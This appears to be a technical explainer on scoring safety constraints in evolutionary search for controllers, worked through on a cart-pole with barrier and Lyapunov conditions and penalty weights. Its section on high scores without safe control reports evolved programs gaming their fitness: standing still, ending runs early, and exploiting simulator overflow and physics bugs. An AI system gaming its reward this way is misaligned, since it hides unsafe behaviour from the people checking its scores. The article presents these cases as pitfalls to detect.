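# Building safety constraints into the fitness function of an evolved controller: method and limits

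## The task: a controller that respects its limits before it starts learning

A controller is a rule that maps the measured state of a system to a command. A thermostat, for example, maps room temperature to heating power. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour from rewards, a controller is called a policy. A controller's parameters are the numbers that determine its behaviour. A simple controller might have two feedback gains, while a neural network can have many thousands of weights.

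Evolutionary search is one way to choose the parameters from which a learning algorithm starts. It varies many candidate parameter sets, scores each by running it, and builds the next candidates from the higher-scoring ones. The score is called the candidate's fitness. If fitness measures only how closely the system follows its target, a candidate can score highest while breaking position or speed limits. If fitness also penalizes those violations, the search tends to return a controller that stays within its limits from the first step. However, the search scores candidates only in the situations it simulates, so a controller that behaves well in all of them may still fail in a situation that lies between them.

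### The control loop

Take a cart on a straight rail, with a motor that pushes it left or right. At regular intervals a computer measures the state (here position and speed) and computes a command (here a force). The force, together with whatever else acts on the cart, determines the next state, and the cycle repeats. Curcio, Mancini and Tronci (2026), in *SMC-ES*, a paper on searching for controllers and testing them statistically, write the cycle as

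xₜ₊₁ = φ(xₜ, uₜ, wₜ), with uₜ = π(xₜ; θ)

where xₜ is the state at step t, uₜ the command, wₜ a disturbance such as a gust or a sensor error, φ the physics of the system, π the controller and θ its parameters.

The reference r is the position the cart should reach or the path it should follow, and the tracking error is the gap between r and the cart's actual position x. A simple controller for the cart is u = k₁(r − x) − k₂v. It pushes the cart towards the reference in proportion to the remaining distance and brakes in proportion to the speed v. Its only parameters are the gains k₁ and k₂.

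A constraint is a condition that must hold at every moment. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (Curcio, Cao and Caccamo, 2026) describes a physical cart that tracks a commanded position on a rail while balancing a pole. The cart must stay within 0.35 m of the middle of the rail and below 2 m/s, the pole must lean by less than 0.8 radians, and the motor can push with at most 10 newtons. The control loop runs 50 times a second.

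Near the end of the rail, accurate tracking can conflict with the constraint. If the reference jumps from 0 to 0.33 m, a fast controller that overshoots by a tenth of the distance reaches 0.363 m and breaks the 0.35 m limit, even though its average tracking error may be smaller than that of a slower controller that never overshoots. From some states, no controller can keep the cart within the limit. A bare cart of 1 kg at 0.30 m, moving outwards at 1 m/s, needs the full 10 newtons immediately to stop at exactly 0.35 m, and at any higher speed it will cross the limit under any controller. Calling a controller feasible, meaning that it satisfies all constraints, is therefore of little use without specifying the scenarios, each of which is a test case with an initial state, a reference and a sequence of disturbances.

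### Evolutionary search, step by step

For the cart with two gains, a search could draw twenty pairs (k₁, k₂) at random and simulate each pair on the same ten scenarios. It would then give each pair one fitness value based on the results, such as the negative of the average tracking error, minus a penalty for any distance outside the limit. Next, it would draw twenty new pairs similar to the better ones and repeat the process until the fitness stopped rising or the allotted computing time ran out.

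The search needs only that one number per candidate, not the equations of motion or their derivatives, so the fitness can include anything a simulator can measure, such as a constraint violation. However, Curcio, Mancini and Tronci note that evolution strategies need many more evaluations than deep reinforcement learning and can get stuck in local optima.

The main variants differ in how they produce the next candidates.

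A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidates and breeds new ones from it. *Are Evolutionary Algorithms Safe Optimizers?* (Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez, 2022) uses a typical one. To choose a parent, the algorithm picks two candidates and keeps the fitter one. Crossover mixes the parameters of two parents, mutation adds a little random noise, and the best of the parents and children together form the next generation.

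CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) keeps a bell-shaped probability distribution over the parameters. In each round it samples candidates, shifts the centre of the distribution towards the better ones, and widens the distribution along directions that brought improvement. If a higher k₁ works on the cart only with a higher k₂, the distribution tilts until it tends to sample higher values of both together. The matrix describing this shape has 3 independent entries for two parameters and about 50 million for ten thousand, which helps explain why CMA-ES does best in low to medium dimensions. It can still handle modest networks. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) used it to set the weights of a neural controller with a hidden layer of 128 neurons.

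The term "evolution strategies", which strictly includes CMA-ES, often stands for a simpler method that suits large networks. This method keeps a single parameter vector θ. It draws a random direction ζ, runs the two controllers θ + ηζ and θ − ηζ, where η is a small step, and measures the difference in their fitness. With t candidates in t/2 such pairs, the search direction is

g = (1/t) Σ (h⁺ − h⁻) ζ

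where h⁺ and h⁻ are the two fitness values of a pair. Directions with a large difference count for more, and θ then moves along g. Both teams around Curcio use this variant with constraints added. So does *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control* (2026), where the aim is to find out how small a network can get and still meet its constraints.

### An offline search, then a learner

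An evolutionary search first picks the controller's initial parameters θ₀ offline. A second algorithm, the learner, then starts from θ₀ and keeps adjusting the parameters, perhaps on the real machine, where friction and payload differ from the simulated values.

In *Rapidly Adaptable Legged Robots via Evolutionary Meta-Learning*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2020) used evolution strategies to train a four-legged robot's controller in a simulator that varied the robot's mass, motor strength, ground friction and control delay. They then transferred the resulting parameters to the real robot, where a hill-climbing learner tried small batches of random changes and kept the best candidate from each batch. In one test, the researchers lowered the battery voltage from 16.8 to 10 volts, far below the simulated minimum of 14.8 volts, and put a 500 g weight on one side, which made the robot veer off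 course. The learner markedly improved the robot's walking after 50 runs, which produced 150 seconds of data.

The fitness in that work was the reward a candidate earned after adaptation, so a starting point that walked badly but adapted fast could beat one that walked well from the outset. The simulator ended a run early if the body sank below 13 cm or tipped too far, but the fitness contained no separate safety score. The searches by the two teams around Curcio do score constraints, but the controller they produce then runs unchanged, with no further learning. The evidence for the full procedure therefore comes from two separate lines of work, one on finding safe controllers and one on learners that start from a given controller.

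Evolution and reinforcement learning can also be combined in other orders. *Surrogate-Assisted Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning Based on Autoencoder and Hyperbolic Neural Network* (2025) distinguishes pure evolutionary search over controllers from hybrids that run both methods side by side. *Evolutionary Policy Optimization* (2025) starts with a gradient-based learner and uses copies of its result as the initial population. Running the search before the learner has a practical advantage over these approaches because it produces one fixed controller between the stages, which an engineer can test before anything moves.

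### Why learners need a safe start

A neural network with random weights produces forces unrelated to the cart's position. Even a constant push of 1 newton moves a 1 kg cart from the centre of the rail past 0.35 m in 0.84 seconds, or 42 control steps. The learner cannot avoid this because it has no data yet. *Safe-To-Explore State Spaces* (Lundell, Krug and colleagues, 2018) calls learning by trial inherently unsafe because the robot cannot predict what its exploratory actions will do. *From Model-Based and Adaptive Control to Evolving Fuzzy Control* (Leite, Škrjanc and Gomide, 2025) gives the same warning about controllers that build their rules online from scratch, especially for systems that are unstable without control, and recommends a conservative fallback controller for the early phase.

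The measured evidence on early violations is weaker than the argument for expecting them. *Robust Action Governor for Uncertain Piecewise Affine Systems with Non-convex Constraints* (2022) reports a simulation in which a controller continued training with ordinary reinforcement learning on a system whose mass differed from the design value. The violation rate fell as learning went on, but occasional violations remained. Because the controller had already been trained, this is not direct evidence about controllers that start with random weights. It does suggest that a starting controller suited to one version of a system can violate constraints on another.

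A bad initial controller is hazardous, and it can also prevent some learning algorithms from working. One example is policy iteration, which belongs to adaptive dynamic programming, a family of algorithms that approach an optimal controller from data. Policy iteration computes the total future cost of the current controller from each state, changes the controller to lower that cost, and repeats. Consider a system with one state variable, xₜ₊₁ = 1.2xₜ + uₜ, the controller u = −kx, and a cost of x² at every step. With k = 0.5, the state shrinks by a factor of 0.7 per step, and the total cost is x₀²/(1 − 0.49), or about 1.96x₀². With k = 0, the state grows by a fifth at each step and the total cost is infinite, so the algorithm has no finite cost to use when it changes the controller.

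*Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation* (Chakrabarty, Jha and colleagues, 2020) requires policy iteration to begin with an admissible controller, one that stabilises the system at finite cost and gives no command at the target state. *Stabilizing Value Iteration with and without Approximation Errors* (2014) attributes the stability of all later controllers in policy iteration to this first one. Value iteration, a related method, can begin from an arbitrary guess of the costs, as *Stabilizer Design for Policy Iteration in Stochastic Linear Quadratic Control* (2026) notes, but the 2014 analysis guarantees stabilising controllers during the iteration only if that guess also comes from an admissible controller.

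Recent work loosens this requirement. *Incremental Policy Iteration for Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Performance Guarantees* (2025) gives a condition on the discount factor, the number below 1 that shrinks the weight of later costs. In the example above, any discount factor below about 0.69 makes the total finite even with k = 0. *Data-Driven Policy Iteration Without an Initial Stabilizing Policy* (2026) starts from costs over a limited number of steps, which are always finite, and lengthens the horizon from there. These methods remove the mathematical obstacle, but they do not keep the cart on its rail in the meantime. Stability does not guarantee that either, since a controller that lets the cart swing out to 0.40 m before it settles is still stabilising. Chakrabarty and colleagues therefore recommend that the first controller on expensive or dangerous equipment should generally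 enforce the constraints as well.

Safe exploration methods, which are designed to learn with few or no constraint violations, usually assume a safe seed, meaning at least one parameter set that satisfies the constraints. According to *A computationally lightweight safe learning algorithm* (2023), initial parameters cannot be guaranteed safe without prior knowledge, so its method assumes a known safe set. The seed may perform very poorly, like a robot arm controller that avoids collisions by barely moving the arm. *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost* (2025) uses the manufacturer's controller as the seed in its robot-arm experiments.

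Such a learner can move further from its seed if the seed has a larger margin, the distance by which the system stays inside its constraint. SafeOpt, a well-known algorithm that Kim and colleagues describe, assumes a maximum rate at which safety can change between neighbouring points, and uses it to infer which neighbours of a safe point are also safe. Suppose the margin changes by at most 0.05 m per unit of gain, and ignore measurement noise. If the seed keeps the cart 0.10 m inside the limit, all gains within 2 units of the seed are known to be safe. If the margin is 0.02 m, that range shrinks to 0.4 units. An evolutionary search can supply a seed with good tracking and a generous margin, but it tests the seed only in simulation, and the learner assumes the seed is safe on the real machine.

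### Three claims behind the word "safe"

"Safe during the search" means that no candidate breaks a constraint while it is being tested. This matters when every trial takes place on real equipment or a living body. Kim and colleagues treat this as a separate problem, with a safety budget that limits the number of unsafe trials. Their example of a zero budget is a study that searched for electrical stimulation settings to treat rats with spinal cord injuries. One method they describe rejects a new candidate if the most similar earlier one was unsafe. The algorithm in *CMA-ES for Safe Optimization* (2024) moves each sample to the nearest point in the region it estimates to be safe. Both methods need a safe candidate to start from, so neither solves the problem of finding the first one.

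A controller is safe at the start of learning if, with its parameters fixed at the values θ₀ produced by the search, it satisfies the constraints when it first runs. A fitness function addresses this directly, because each fitness value comes from runs of one fixed parameter set. In random tests on the simulated cart, Curcio, Cao and Caccamo found no violations by their evolved controller. A controller trained with soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, broke a constraint in 13.66 percent of scenarios, and a variant trained with explicit constraint terms did so in 2.55 percent. The evolutionary search had also trained on counterexamples found in earlier rounds of testing, so the difference does not measure the effect of the fitness function alone.

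"Safe throughout learning" requires every controller that the learner passes through to satisfy the constraints. Calvo-Fullana, Chamon and Paternain (2021), in *Towards Safe Continuing Task Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish "learning safety" from "learning safely", and only the latter meets this standard. *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2025) points out that constraints restrict both the exploration of new actions and the use of what the algorithm already knows. The fitness function cannot enforce the constraints during learning, because it scored θ₀ but not the θ₁ that the learner's first update produces. A learner whose reward counts only tracking error may well raise k₁ on the cart and use up the margin that the search had built in. Protection at this stage has to come from another mechanism, such as a safety filter, which changes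 dangerous commands at run time, or a controller with the intervention built in, which Cao, Zhao and Hovakimyan (2026) tested on a physical cart-pole in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*.

The usual terms make these claims easy to confuse. Curcio, Mancini and Tronci divide the field into safe exploration, which avoids failures during learning, and safe deployment, which concerns the finished controller. In a two-stage procedure, "during learning" could refer to either stage, and the controller installed on the machine after the search is not yet finished, because learning will change it.

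### Why the search runs in simulation

A penalty for violations affects the ranking only if some candidates violate the limit. If all twenty pairs of gains keep the cart inside 0.35 m, every penalty is zero and gives the search no information about which gains would exceed the limit. The search finds that boundary by running candidates that cross it. On hardware this would be slow and destructive. Testing twenty candidates on ten scenarios over a hundred generations takes 20,000 runs. At 20 seconds each, the length of a run on the physical cart, they would take more than four and a half days, even without pauses for repairs. In a simulator, crashes use only computing time, and the runs can proceed in parallel.

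The drawback is that the winning controller has been tested only on a model. Curcio, Cao and Caccamo trained controllers in stages, over a growing region of initial states, and ended each stage with a statistical test in simulation. The first-stage controller trained without added noise passed its test but failed to stabilise the real cart. The last-stage controller did stabilise it. So did a first-stage controller trained with artificial noise on its sensors and motor commands, though less steadily than its last-stage counterpart.

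## Turning a safety constraint into a score

"Stay within 0.35 m of the middle of the rail" is either true or false at each moment of a run, but an evolutionary search needs a number that shows which of two candidates did better. The usual first step is to write the constraint as an inequality,

c(xₜ, uₜ) ≤ 0

where c is a function of the state and the command that is negative inside the limit and positive outside it. For the rail, c is the cart's distance from the middle minus 0.35 m. At 0.30 m, c is −0.05 and the cart has a margin of 5 cm. At 0.40 m, c is 0.05, a violation of 5 cm. The motor limit takes the same form, with c equal to the size of the force minus 10 newtons.

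A simulated run produces one value of c per step, written cₜ below. The safety score condenses the whole series into one number.

### Six scores for two runs

Suppose two candidates, A and B, both have to move the cart from the middle of the rail to 0.33 m. Their positions in metres, at intervals of 0.2 seconds, are:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
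| B | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

A overshoots the limit once, by 5 cm, and comes back. B approaches more slowly but settles 2 cm outside the limit. Some of the six usual scores rate A better, and others rate B better.

| Safety score | Formula | A | B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any violation | 1 if cₜ > 0 at some step, otherwise 0 | 1 | 1 | tie |
| Number of violating steps | count of steps with cₜ > 0 | 1 | 4 | A |
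| Summed violation | Σ max(0, cₜ) | 0.05 | 0.08 | A |
| Worst violation | largest max(0, cₜ) | 0.05 | 0.02 | B |
| Smallest margin | smallest −cₜ | −0.05 | −0.02 | B |
| Time until first failure | first time with cₜ > 0 | 0.6 s | 0.8 s | B |

The first four measure harm, so the fitness function subtracts them. The last two measure safety, so it adds them.

The right ranking depends on what the limit protects. If a steel buffer stands at 0.38 m, A hits it and B does not, yet the summed violation ranks A as better. If a cable rubs against the frame beyond 0.35 m, B does more damage because it stays there longer. Squaring each violation before summing gives large violations more weight and reverses the order in this example, with totals of 0.0025 for A and 0.0016 for B.

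### What each score gives the search

A yes-or-no score is easy to interpret, but it can't rank candidates when they all fail. If all twenty pairs of gains leave the rail in all ten scenarios, they get the same score, even if one pair left it by only a millimetre. When an evolution strategy compares two of these candidates, the difference between their safety scores is zero, so the safety score contributes nothing to the search direction.

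*AutoCost* (He, Zhao and Liu, 2023) reports a related problem in reinforcement learning. Two standard algorithms, trained with a cost only for states that broke a constraint, still violated constraints after convergence, even when the permitted cost was zero. The researchers then penalized every step that brought the robot closer to a constraint. One algorithm soon stopped violating constraints but did its task much worse. The other came close to zero violations and kept a satisfactory reward. An evolutionary search then found an additional cost function, a small network with 41 parameters, and the algorithms trained with it reached zero violations. These algorithms were gradient-based, so the experiments support denser safety signals in general but do not show which of the six scores suits an evolutionary search.

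Counting the time steps that violate a constraint gives the search more information, but the count changes only in whole steps and ignores the size of each violation. A cart at 0.351 m counts the same as a cart at 0.50 m. The summed violation depends on both size and duration, so even a small improvement usually changes it. *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control* uses this score and keeps a separate sum for each constraint. Recording the same run 50 times a second instead of 5 makes the sum about ten times as large, unless the program multiplies each term by the time step.

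The worst violation depends on only one moment. If a change in the gains shortens B's stay outside the limit from four steps to one, its worst violation is still 0.02 m, so this measure does not reflect the improvement.

All four violation scores are zero for any candidate that satisfies the constraint, so they cannot distinguish between such candidates. Controllers whose carts peak at 0.34 m and 0.25 m both have zero violation, although their margins are 1 cm and 10 cm. The smallest margin separates them, which matters when a learner will later change the parameters. However, it always rewards more distance from the limit, and the cart achieves the largest margin, 0.35 m, by never leaving the middle. A simple compromise is to cap the margin, for instance at 5 cm, so that candidates gain nothing by staying further inside.

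*Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) explains two methods for proving that a controlled system can stay safe. One of them, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, is also based on the smallest margin. For each starting state, it computes the largest value of the smallest margin that any sequence of commands could achieve. If a bare cart of 1 kg starts at 0.30 m and moves outwards at 1.2 m/s, full braking stops it at 0.372 m, which is 0.022 m past the limit, so the best possible value is −0.022 m. A candidate that scores −0.022 m in this scenario has made no mistake, and rejecting it would discard a good controller for failing a test that no controller could pass.

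Time until first failure is most useful early in the search. If the pole falls over within a second under every random controller, this score still correctly ranks a candidate that balances it for 0.9 seconds above one that manages 0.4. The score does not measure anything that happens after the failure, and it cannot distinguish between candidates that survive the whole run. It also favours slow controllers that reach the limit late.

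The score should use every step of the simulation, even if the program stores fewer. Wang and colleagues warn that a system can be unsafe between checks. With a force limit of 10 newtons, a 1 kg cart that crosses the rail limit and returns between two checks 0.02 seconds apart can overshoot by at most half a millimetre. If the checks are 0.2 seconds apart, it can overshoot by up to 5 cm without being detected.

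### Constraints in different units

A controller usually has several constraints, and their units affect the ranking. The cart-pole in *Micro Neural Policies* has limits on its position, its speed, the pole's angle and the pole's rotation (4 radians per second). Exceeding each limit by 10% gives violations of 0.035 for position, 0.2 for speed, 0.08 for angle and 0.4 for rotation. In a plain sum, rotation counts more than eleven times as much as position. Measuring position in centimetres would turn 0.035 into 3.5 and make it the largest term.

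Using the smallest margin as the score has the same defect. Suppose the cart is at 0.10 m and the pole rotates at 3.7 radians per second. The raw margins are 0.25 and 0.3, so the score is the position margin, even though the cart is far from its limit. Dividing each margin by its limit gives 0.71 for the position and 0.075 for the rotation, so the score is now based on the rotation, which is close to its limit.

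Researchers in falsification, the automated search for counterexamples, call this the scale problem. *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* (2019) notes that the efficiency of such a search can depend on the choice of units. *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* (2023) shows that dividing everything by one common range does not solve the problem. Its example requires a car either to stay below a speed of 50 for ten seconds or to exceed 2,700 engine revolutions per minute at some point within thirty seconds. If the car's highest speed is 5, it meets the first condition with a margin of 45. Since one condition is enough, that is also the margin of the whole requirement. Dividing it by 2,100, the largest possible margin for the engine, gives about 0.02, which suggests that the car barely met the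 requirement. Dividing it by 50, the largest possible margin for the speed, gives 0.9.

Scaling violations by the limit or by the range makes them comparable in size but doesn't account for harm. Exceeding the pole angle limit by a tenth may be harmless while exceeding the position limit by a tenth breaks the cart, so an engineer has to judge how harmful each violation is and weight it accordingly.

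### Scoring one step at a time

All six scores require a whole run. Alternatively, one can put the simulated system in some state x, apply the candidate's command once, and compare x with the next state x⁺. This takes little computation and can start from states that ordinary runs rarely reach. Control theory has single-step conditions that would guarantee that the whole run is safe if they held at every state.

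One of them uses a barrier function h, which is zero or positive on a chosen set of states, all of them inside the constraint. This set is the safe set. As *Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2026) formulates it, the condition is

h(x⁺) ≥ (1 − γ) h(x), with 0 < γ ≤ 1

With γ = 0.1, an h of 10 cm can fall no lower than 9 cm after one step and 8.1 cm after two. After k steps it is still at least (1 − γ)ᵏ times its starting value, so it never becomes negative. If the condition held at every state of the safe set, a run that began inside would stay inside. A trajectory score cannot guarantee this, because a run that was safe for 20 seconds may fail in the twenty-first. A smaller γ forces the system to approach the edge more slowly. *Shield Model Predictive Path Integral* (2023) adds that a system that starts outside the safe set converges back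 to it if the same condition also holds there.

The distance to the limit alone will not do as h. A cart at 0.30 m that moves outwards at 1 m/s has 5 cm left. Even with full braking, it covers 1.8 cm in the next 0.02 seconds, and its distance to the limit drops to 3.2 cm, while the condition with γ = 0.1 demands 4.5 cm. The score would penalize every possible controller there, including the one that brakes perfectly and stops at 0.35 m. For outward motion, a better choice subtracts the stopping distance:

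h = 0.35 − position − speed²/20

Under full braking this h stays constant, so at least one permitted command satisfies the condition. Finding such a function is easy for a bare cart but much harder in general. Wang and colleagues note that no universal formula exists.

A program can turn the condition into a safety score by summing max(0, (1 − γ)h(x) − h(x⁺)) over a set of test states. The guarantee requires the condition to hold at every state of the safe set, but the program can test only finitely many. Reinforcement learning researchers have similarly built barrier functions into rewards, as well as into training losses, constraints and safety filters (Kushwaha and Biron, 2026, *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*).

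A Lyapunov function V plays a different role. It is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, like a measure of remaining energy, and the condition is that it falls at each step:

V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − α) V(x), with 0 < α ≤ 1

*Enhancing Feasibility and Safety of Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2021) points out that the upper bound on V then shrinks exponentially, and the system settles at its target. This alone does not keep the cart on the rail, because V can fall while the position grows if the speed drops enough. Even if V fell at every state in the safe set, this would protect only runs that start with a low enough V. Take V = position² + 0.04 · speed², with the target in the middle of the rail. Any position beyond the 0.35 m limit has a V above 0.1225. A cart at rest at 0.30 m starts with V = 0.09, so it cannot reach the limit if V keeps falling. A cart at 0.30 m with a speed of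 1 m/s starts with V = 0.13, so a falling V does not rule out reaching the limit.

Verdier and Mazo (2020), in *Formal controller synthesis for hybrid systems using genetic programming*, combined the two ideas and evolved the function V along with the controller. Each candidate pairs a formula for the controller with a formula for V. V must be zero or negative at every initial state and positive on the border of the safe set. Wherever V is zero or negative outside the goal, it must fall at a minimum rate or faster. If a pair meets these conditions, V starts at or below zero on every run and keeps falling while the system is outside the goal, so the system cannot cross the border, where V is positive, and must eventually enter the goal.

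Their fitness scores each condition on sampled states. The error e at a state is zero if the condition holds and equals the size of the violation otherwise, and the score is

1 / (1 + ‖e‖)

where ‖e‖ is the square root of the summed squared errors. Errors of 0, 0.3 and 0.4 at three states give 1/1.5, or about 0.67, and a candidate with no errors gets 1. The conditions on the shape of V come first, and the weight of each later condition depends on the scores for the earlier ones. This makes sense because the fall of a badly shaped V proves nothing. The samples supply only half of the maximum fitness. The other half comes from a program that tries to prove each condition for the whole set of states and returns counterexamples if it fails.

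For a pendulum on a cart, one run produced a controller with two gains. It multiplies the pendulum's angle by −11.08 and its angular velocity by −9.33, adds the products, and clips the sum to the permitted force. The same run produced a quadratic V with four coefficients, and the proof program confirmed the controller and V together.

One-step scores can also penalize a candidate whose runs are all safe, either at states it would never reach or because h or V is a poor choice. For an engineer who has a simulator but no suitable h or V, trajectory scores are the practical starting point.

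### High scores without safe control

An evolutionary search keeps whatever raises the fitness score, so it is likely to find any behaviour that scores well without controlling the system safely.

The simplest case is a cart that starts in the middle of the rail and never moves. It has no violations and the largest margin, so only the tracking term in the fitness counts against it. *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (2018) describes the same outcome in simulated walking robots. In one task, a humanoid received 5 points for each time step it stayed up, so standing still for 1,000 time steps earned almost 5,000 points. Such bonuses led the search, a close relative of evolution strategies, to controllers that stood still for the whole run. A controller that tries to walk usually falls early at first and loses the bonus for the remaining time steps.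 The researchers subtracted the bonus during training.

A controller can also score well by ending the run early, because many simulators stop when a constraint breaks and a stopped run collects no more penalties. Suppose a run lasts 1,000 steps and fitness starts at zero, with the tracking error and any violation subtracted at each step. A safe controller with an average error of 0.02 m loses 20 points. A controller that runs off the rail after 25 steps, with an average error of 0.2 m, loses about 5 points plus a tiny amount for the violation, so it ranks higher. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers, describes a close parallel in software repair, where an evolutionary program had to fix a faulty sorting routine. The tests checked only whether the output was in order, so the evolved version passed by returning an empty list.

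A fitness function can include a safety constraint by penalizing a failed candidate for the time left in its trial when it failed. *Failure-Free Genetic Algorithm Optimization of a System Controller* (Sazonov, Del Gobbo and colleagues, 2003) builds this penalty into a genetic algorithm for a controller that balances a rod on a cart. Each candidate supplies the parameters for a LEARNING controller, which runs for up to T seconds. A switch hands control to a SAFE controller, which engineers have already validated, if the cart moves more than 10 cm from the middle, the rod tilts by more than 5.7 degrees, or either moves too fast. The SAFE controller then has five seconds to bring the system back for the next candidate.

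A candidate that lasts the full time receives the cost

F = ∫₀ᵀ [(P/P_W)² + (A/A_W)²] dt

where P is the cart's position, A is the rod's angle, and P_W and A_W set their relative importance. Lower values of F are better, so in the convention used here the fitness is −F. If the SAFE controller takes over at time M, the integral stops at M and the candidate pays an additional

(0.1T + T − M) · [(P_M/P_W)² + (A_M/A_W)²]

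where P_M and A_M are the largest possible displacement and angle. The printed formula applies the first factor to the position term only, probably because of a missing bracket. The candidate thus pays for the rest of the run as if the cart had stood at the end of the rail with the rod fully tilted, plus a tenth of the run on top.

Without that extra tenth, a failure in the last moment would add almost nothing to a candidate's cost. If P_M and A_M are 0.5 m and 0.5 radians, the ends of the ranges the controller accepts as input, the penalty per second is at least 25 times the highest cost per second a surviving candidate can incur inside the switching limits. A survivor's total is then at most 0.04 of the maximum cost for a full run, while every failure's is at least 0.1. All survivors therefore rank above all failures, and candidates that last longer generally rank higher, so the rule accounts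 for the time until first failure without a separate term.

Sazonov and colleagues ran 500 generations of 100 candidates on a numerical model of the cart. In 50 test runs, the cart never reached the end of the rail and the rod never fell. On average, the evolved controllers had 49 percent less position error and 21 percent less angle error than the SAFE controller. During the search, the backup prevented failures, while the fitness rule only favoured candidates that avoided triggering it. The controllers had also evolved only within the switching limits. The researchers therefore recommend either setting limits wide enough to cover every state the controller will encounter or keeping a backup in place after the search.

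Errors in the simulator are harder to guard against, because they corrupt c and therefore all six scores. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes how Feldt, in 1997, evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier. The aircraft hooks onto a cable attached to two drums, and the software controls the pressure on them. A good solution had to stop the aircraft while putting little stress on the aircraft, hook, cable and pilot. Feldt expected the search to take many generations, but solutions with nearly perfect scores appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. The evolved software produced forces so large that the number overflowed the computer's memory and rolled over, sometimes to zero. The simulator then registered no stress and gave a perfect score to braking that would have been disastrous on a real aircraft.

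Other cases in the collection exploit the way simulators divide time into steps. Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots in a simulator that used longer time steps for bodies with fewer cells. The robots shrank to a few cells, sank into the ground between two steps, and drifted along on the force the simulator used to push them out. Because the collection selects striking stories, it can't be used to estimate how often such things happen, but newer cases have been reported. In the University of Tsukuba's *EC surprising us again* (2026), a teacher describes a student's genetic algorithm that evolved a robot that used a bug in the physics simulation to fly away.

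Rerunning the winner with a time step half as long would probably expose a robot like Cheney's, whose movement depended on coarse steps. It might not expose an overflow, so the program should also check each force before computing the score and treat any physically impossible value as a failure. The flying robot was discovered because the teacher, who knew the problem was tricky, asked for a video of the best candidate.

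## Choosing the penalty weight, and what it costs in tracking

An evolutionary search ranks candidates by one number, so an engineer has to combine the safety score with the tracking error. The simplest way is a fixed penalty:

fitness = −(J + w · V)

where J is the tracking cost, V the violation and w the penalty weight. With w = 0, violations do not count. The higher the weight, the more tracking accuracy the search gives up to remove a given violation.

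The weight w sets how much lower the tracking cost J must be to offset a given increase in violation V. With w = 2, a candidate with 0.01 more violation than its rival needs a tracking cost 0.02 lower to have the same fitness. The right weight therefore depends on the units and the sampling rate, which can change the size of both J and V. A weight copied from another project is of little use unless that project calculated J and V the same way.

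### A cart with one gain to choose

The tracking performance lost to a constraint can be calculated exactly for a bare, frictionless 1 kg cart, whose acceleration equals the command u. The controller is again u = k₁(r − x) − k₂v. The cart starts at rest, and the reference moves from 0 to 1 m. With k₁ fixed at 4, the search chooses only the braking gain k₂. The cart may overshoot the target by at most 10 percent. Because the system is linear, the percentages below also hold for a shorter step that fits on the rail.

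The gap e = r − x obeys

e″ + k₂e′ + 4e = 0

and its behaviour depends on the damping ratio z = k₂/4. Below z = 1 the cart swings past the target and back. At z = 1 or above it approaches without overshoot.

Take the squared gap, integrated over time, as the tracking cost J. Multiplying the equation once by e and once by e′, and integrating both results, gives

J = k₂/8 + 1/(2k₂) = (1 + 4z²)/(8z)

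The first term grows with k₂ because strong braking slows the approach. The second grows as k₂ falls, because weak braking lets the cart oscillate. For z below 1, the overshoot as a fraction of the step is

exp(−πz/√(1 − z²))

The tracking cost is lowest at z = 0.5, where J = 0.500. The overshoot there is 16.3 percent. The constraint binds because the best tracker exceeds the 10 percent limit. A limit of 20 percent would not bind, and the search would return the same controller with or without a penalty.

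Above z = 0.5, J rises steadily while the overshoot falls, so the cheapest permitted controller sits exactly on the limit.

| Overshoot limit | Damping ratio z | Braking gain k₂ | Tracking cost J | Increase in J | Linear penalty exact above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (16.3% results) | 0.500 | 2.00 | 0.500 | – | – |
| 10% | 0.591 | 2.36 | 0.507 | 1.4% | w = 0.24 |
| 5% | 0.690 | 2.76 | 0.526 | 5.2% | w = 0.57 |
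| 1% | 0.826 | 3.30 | 0.564 | 12.9% | w = 1.80 |
| 0% | 1.000 | 4.00 | 0.625 | 25.0% | no finite weight |

Removing the first few percentage points of overshoot raises J very little, because J is nearly flat around its minimum. Removing the last point, from 1 percent to zero, raises J by 0.061, almost as much as removing the previous fifteen points combined.

### Linear and quadratic penalties

Let V be the amount by which the overshoot exceeds its limit, as a fraction of the step, so an overshoot of 13 percent against a limit of 10 percent gives V = 0.03. With penalty weight w, a linear penalty subtracts wV from the fitness, and a quadratic one subtracts wV².

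Suppose a controller overshoots by slightly more than 10 percent, and we make it brake a little harder. In this region, each unit of overshoot removed adds about 0.24 to J and, if the penalty is linear, reduces the penalty by w. If w is above 0.24, the penalty always falls by more than J rises, so the fitness keeps rising until the violation is gone. The penalty is then exact, meaning that the candidate with the highest fitness is also the best one that satisfies the constraint. If w is below 0.24, the fitness stops rising before the cart is inside the limit.

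Under a quadratic penalty, removing overshoot lowers the penalty by 2wV per unit, which approaches zero as V does. The optimum therefore retains a small violation however large w is, because removing the last of the overshoot would worsen tracking by more than it lowers the penalty.

| Penalty | Weight w | Overshoot of the best candidate | Tracking cost J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.1 | 13.4% | 0.501 |
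| Linear | 0.2 | 10.8% | 0.505 |
| Linear | any above 0.24 | 10.0% | 0.507 |
| Quadratic | 1 | 14.0% | 0.501 |
| Quadratic | 10 | 11.0% | 0.505 |
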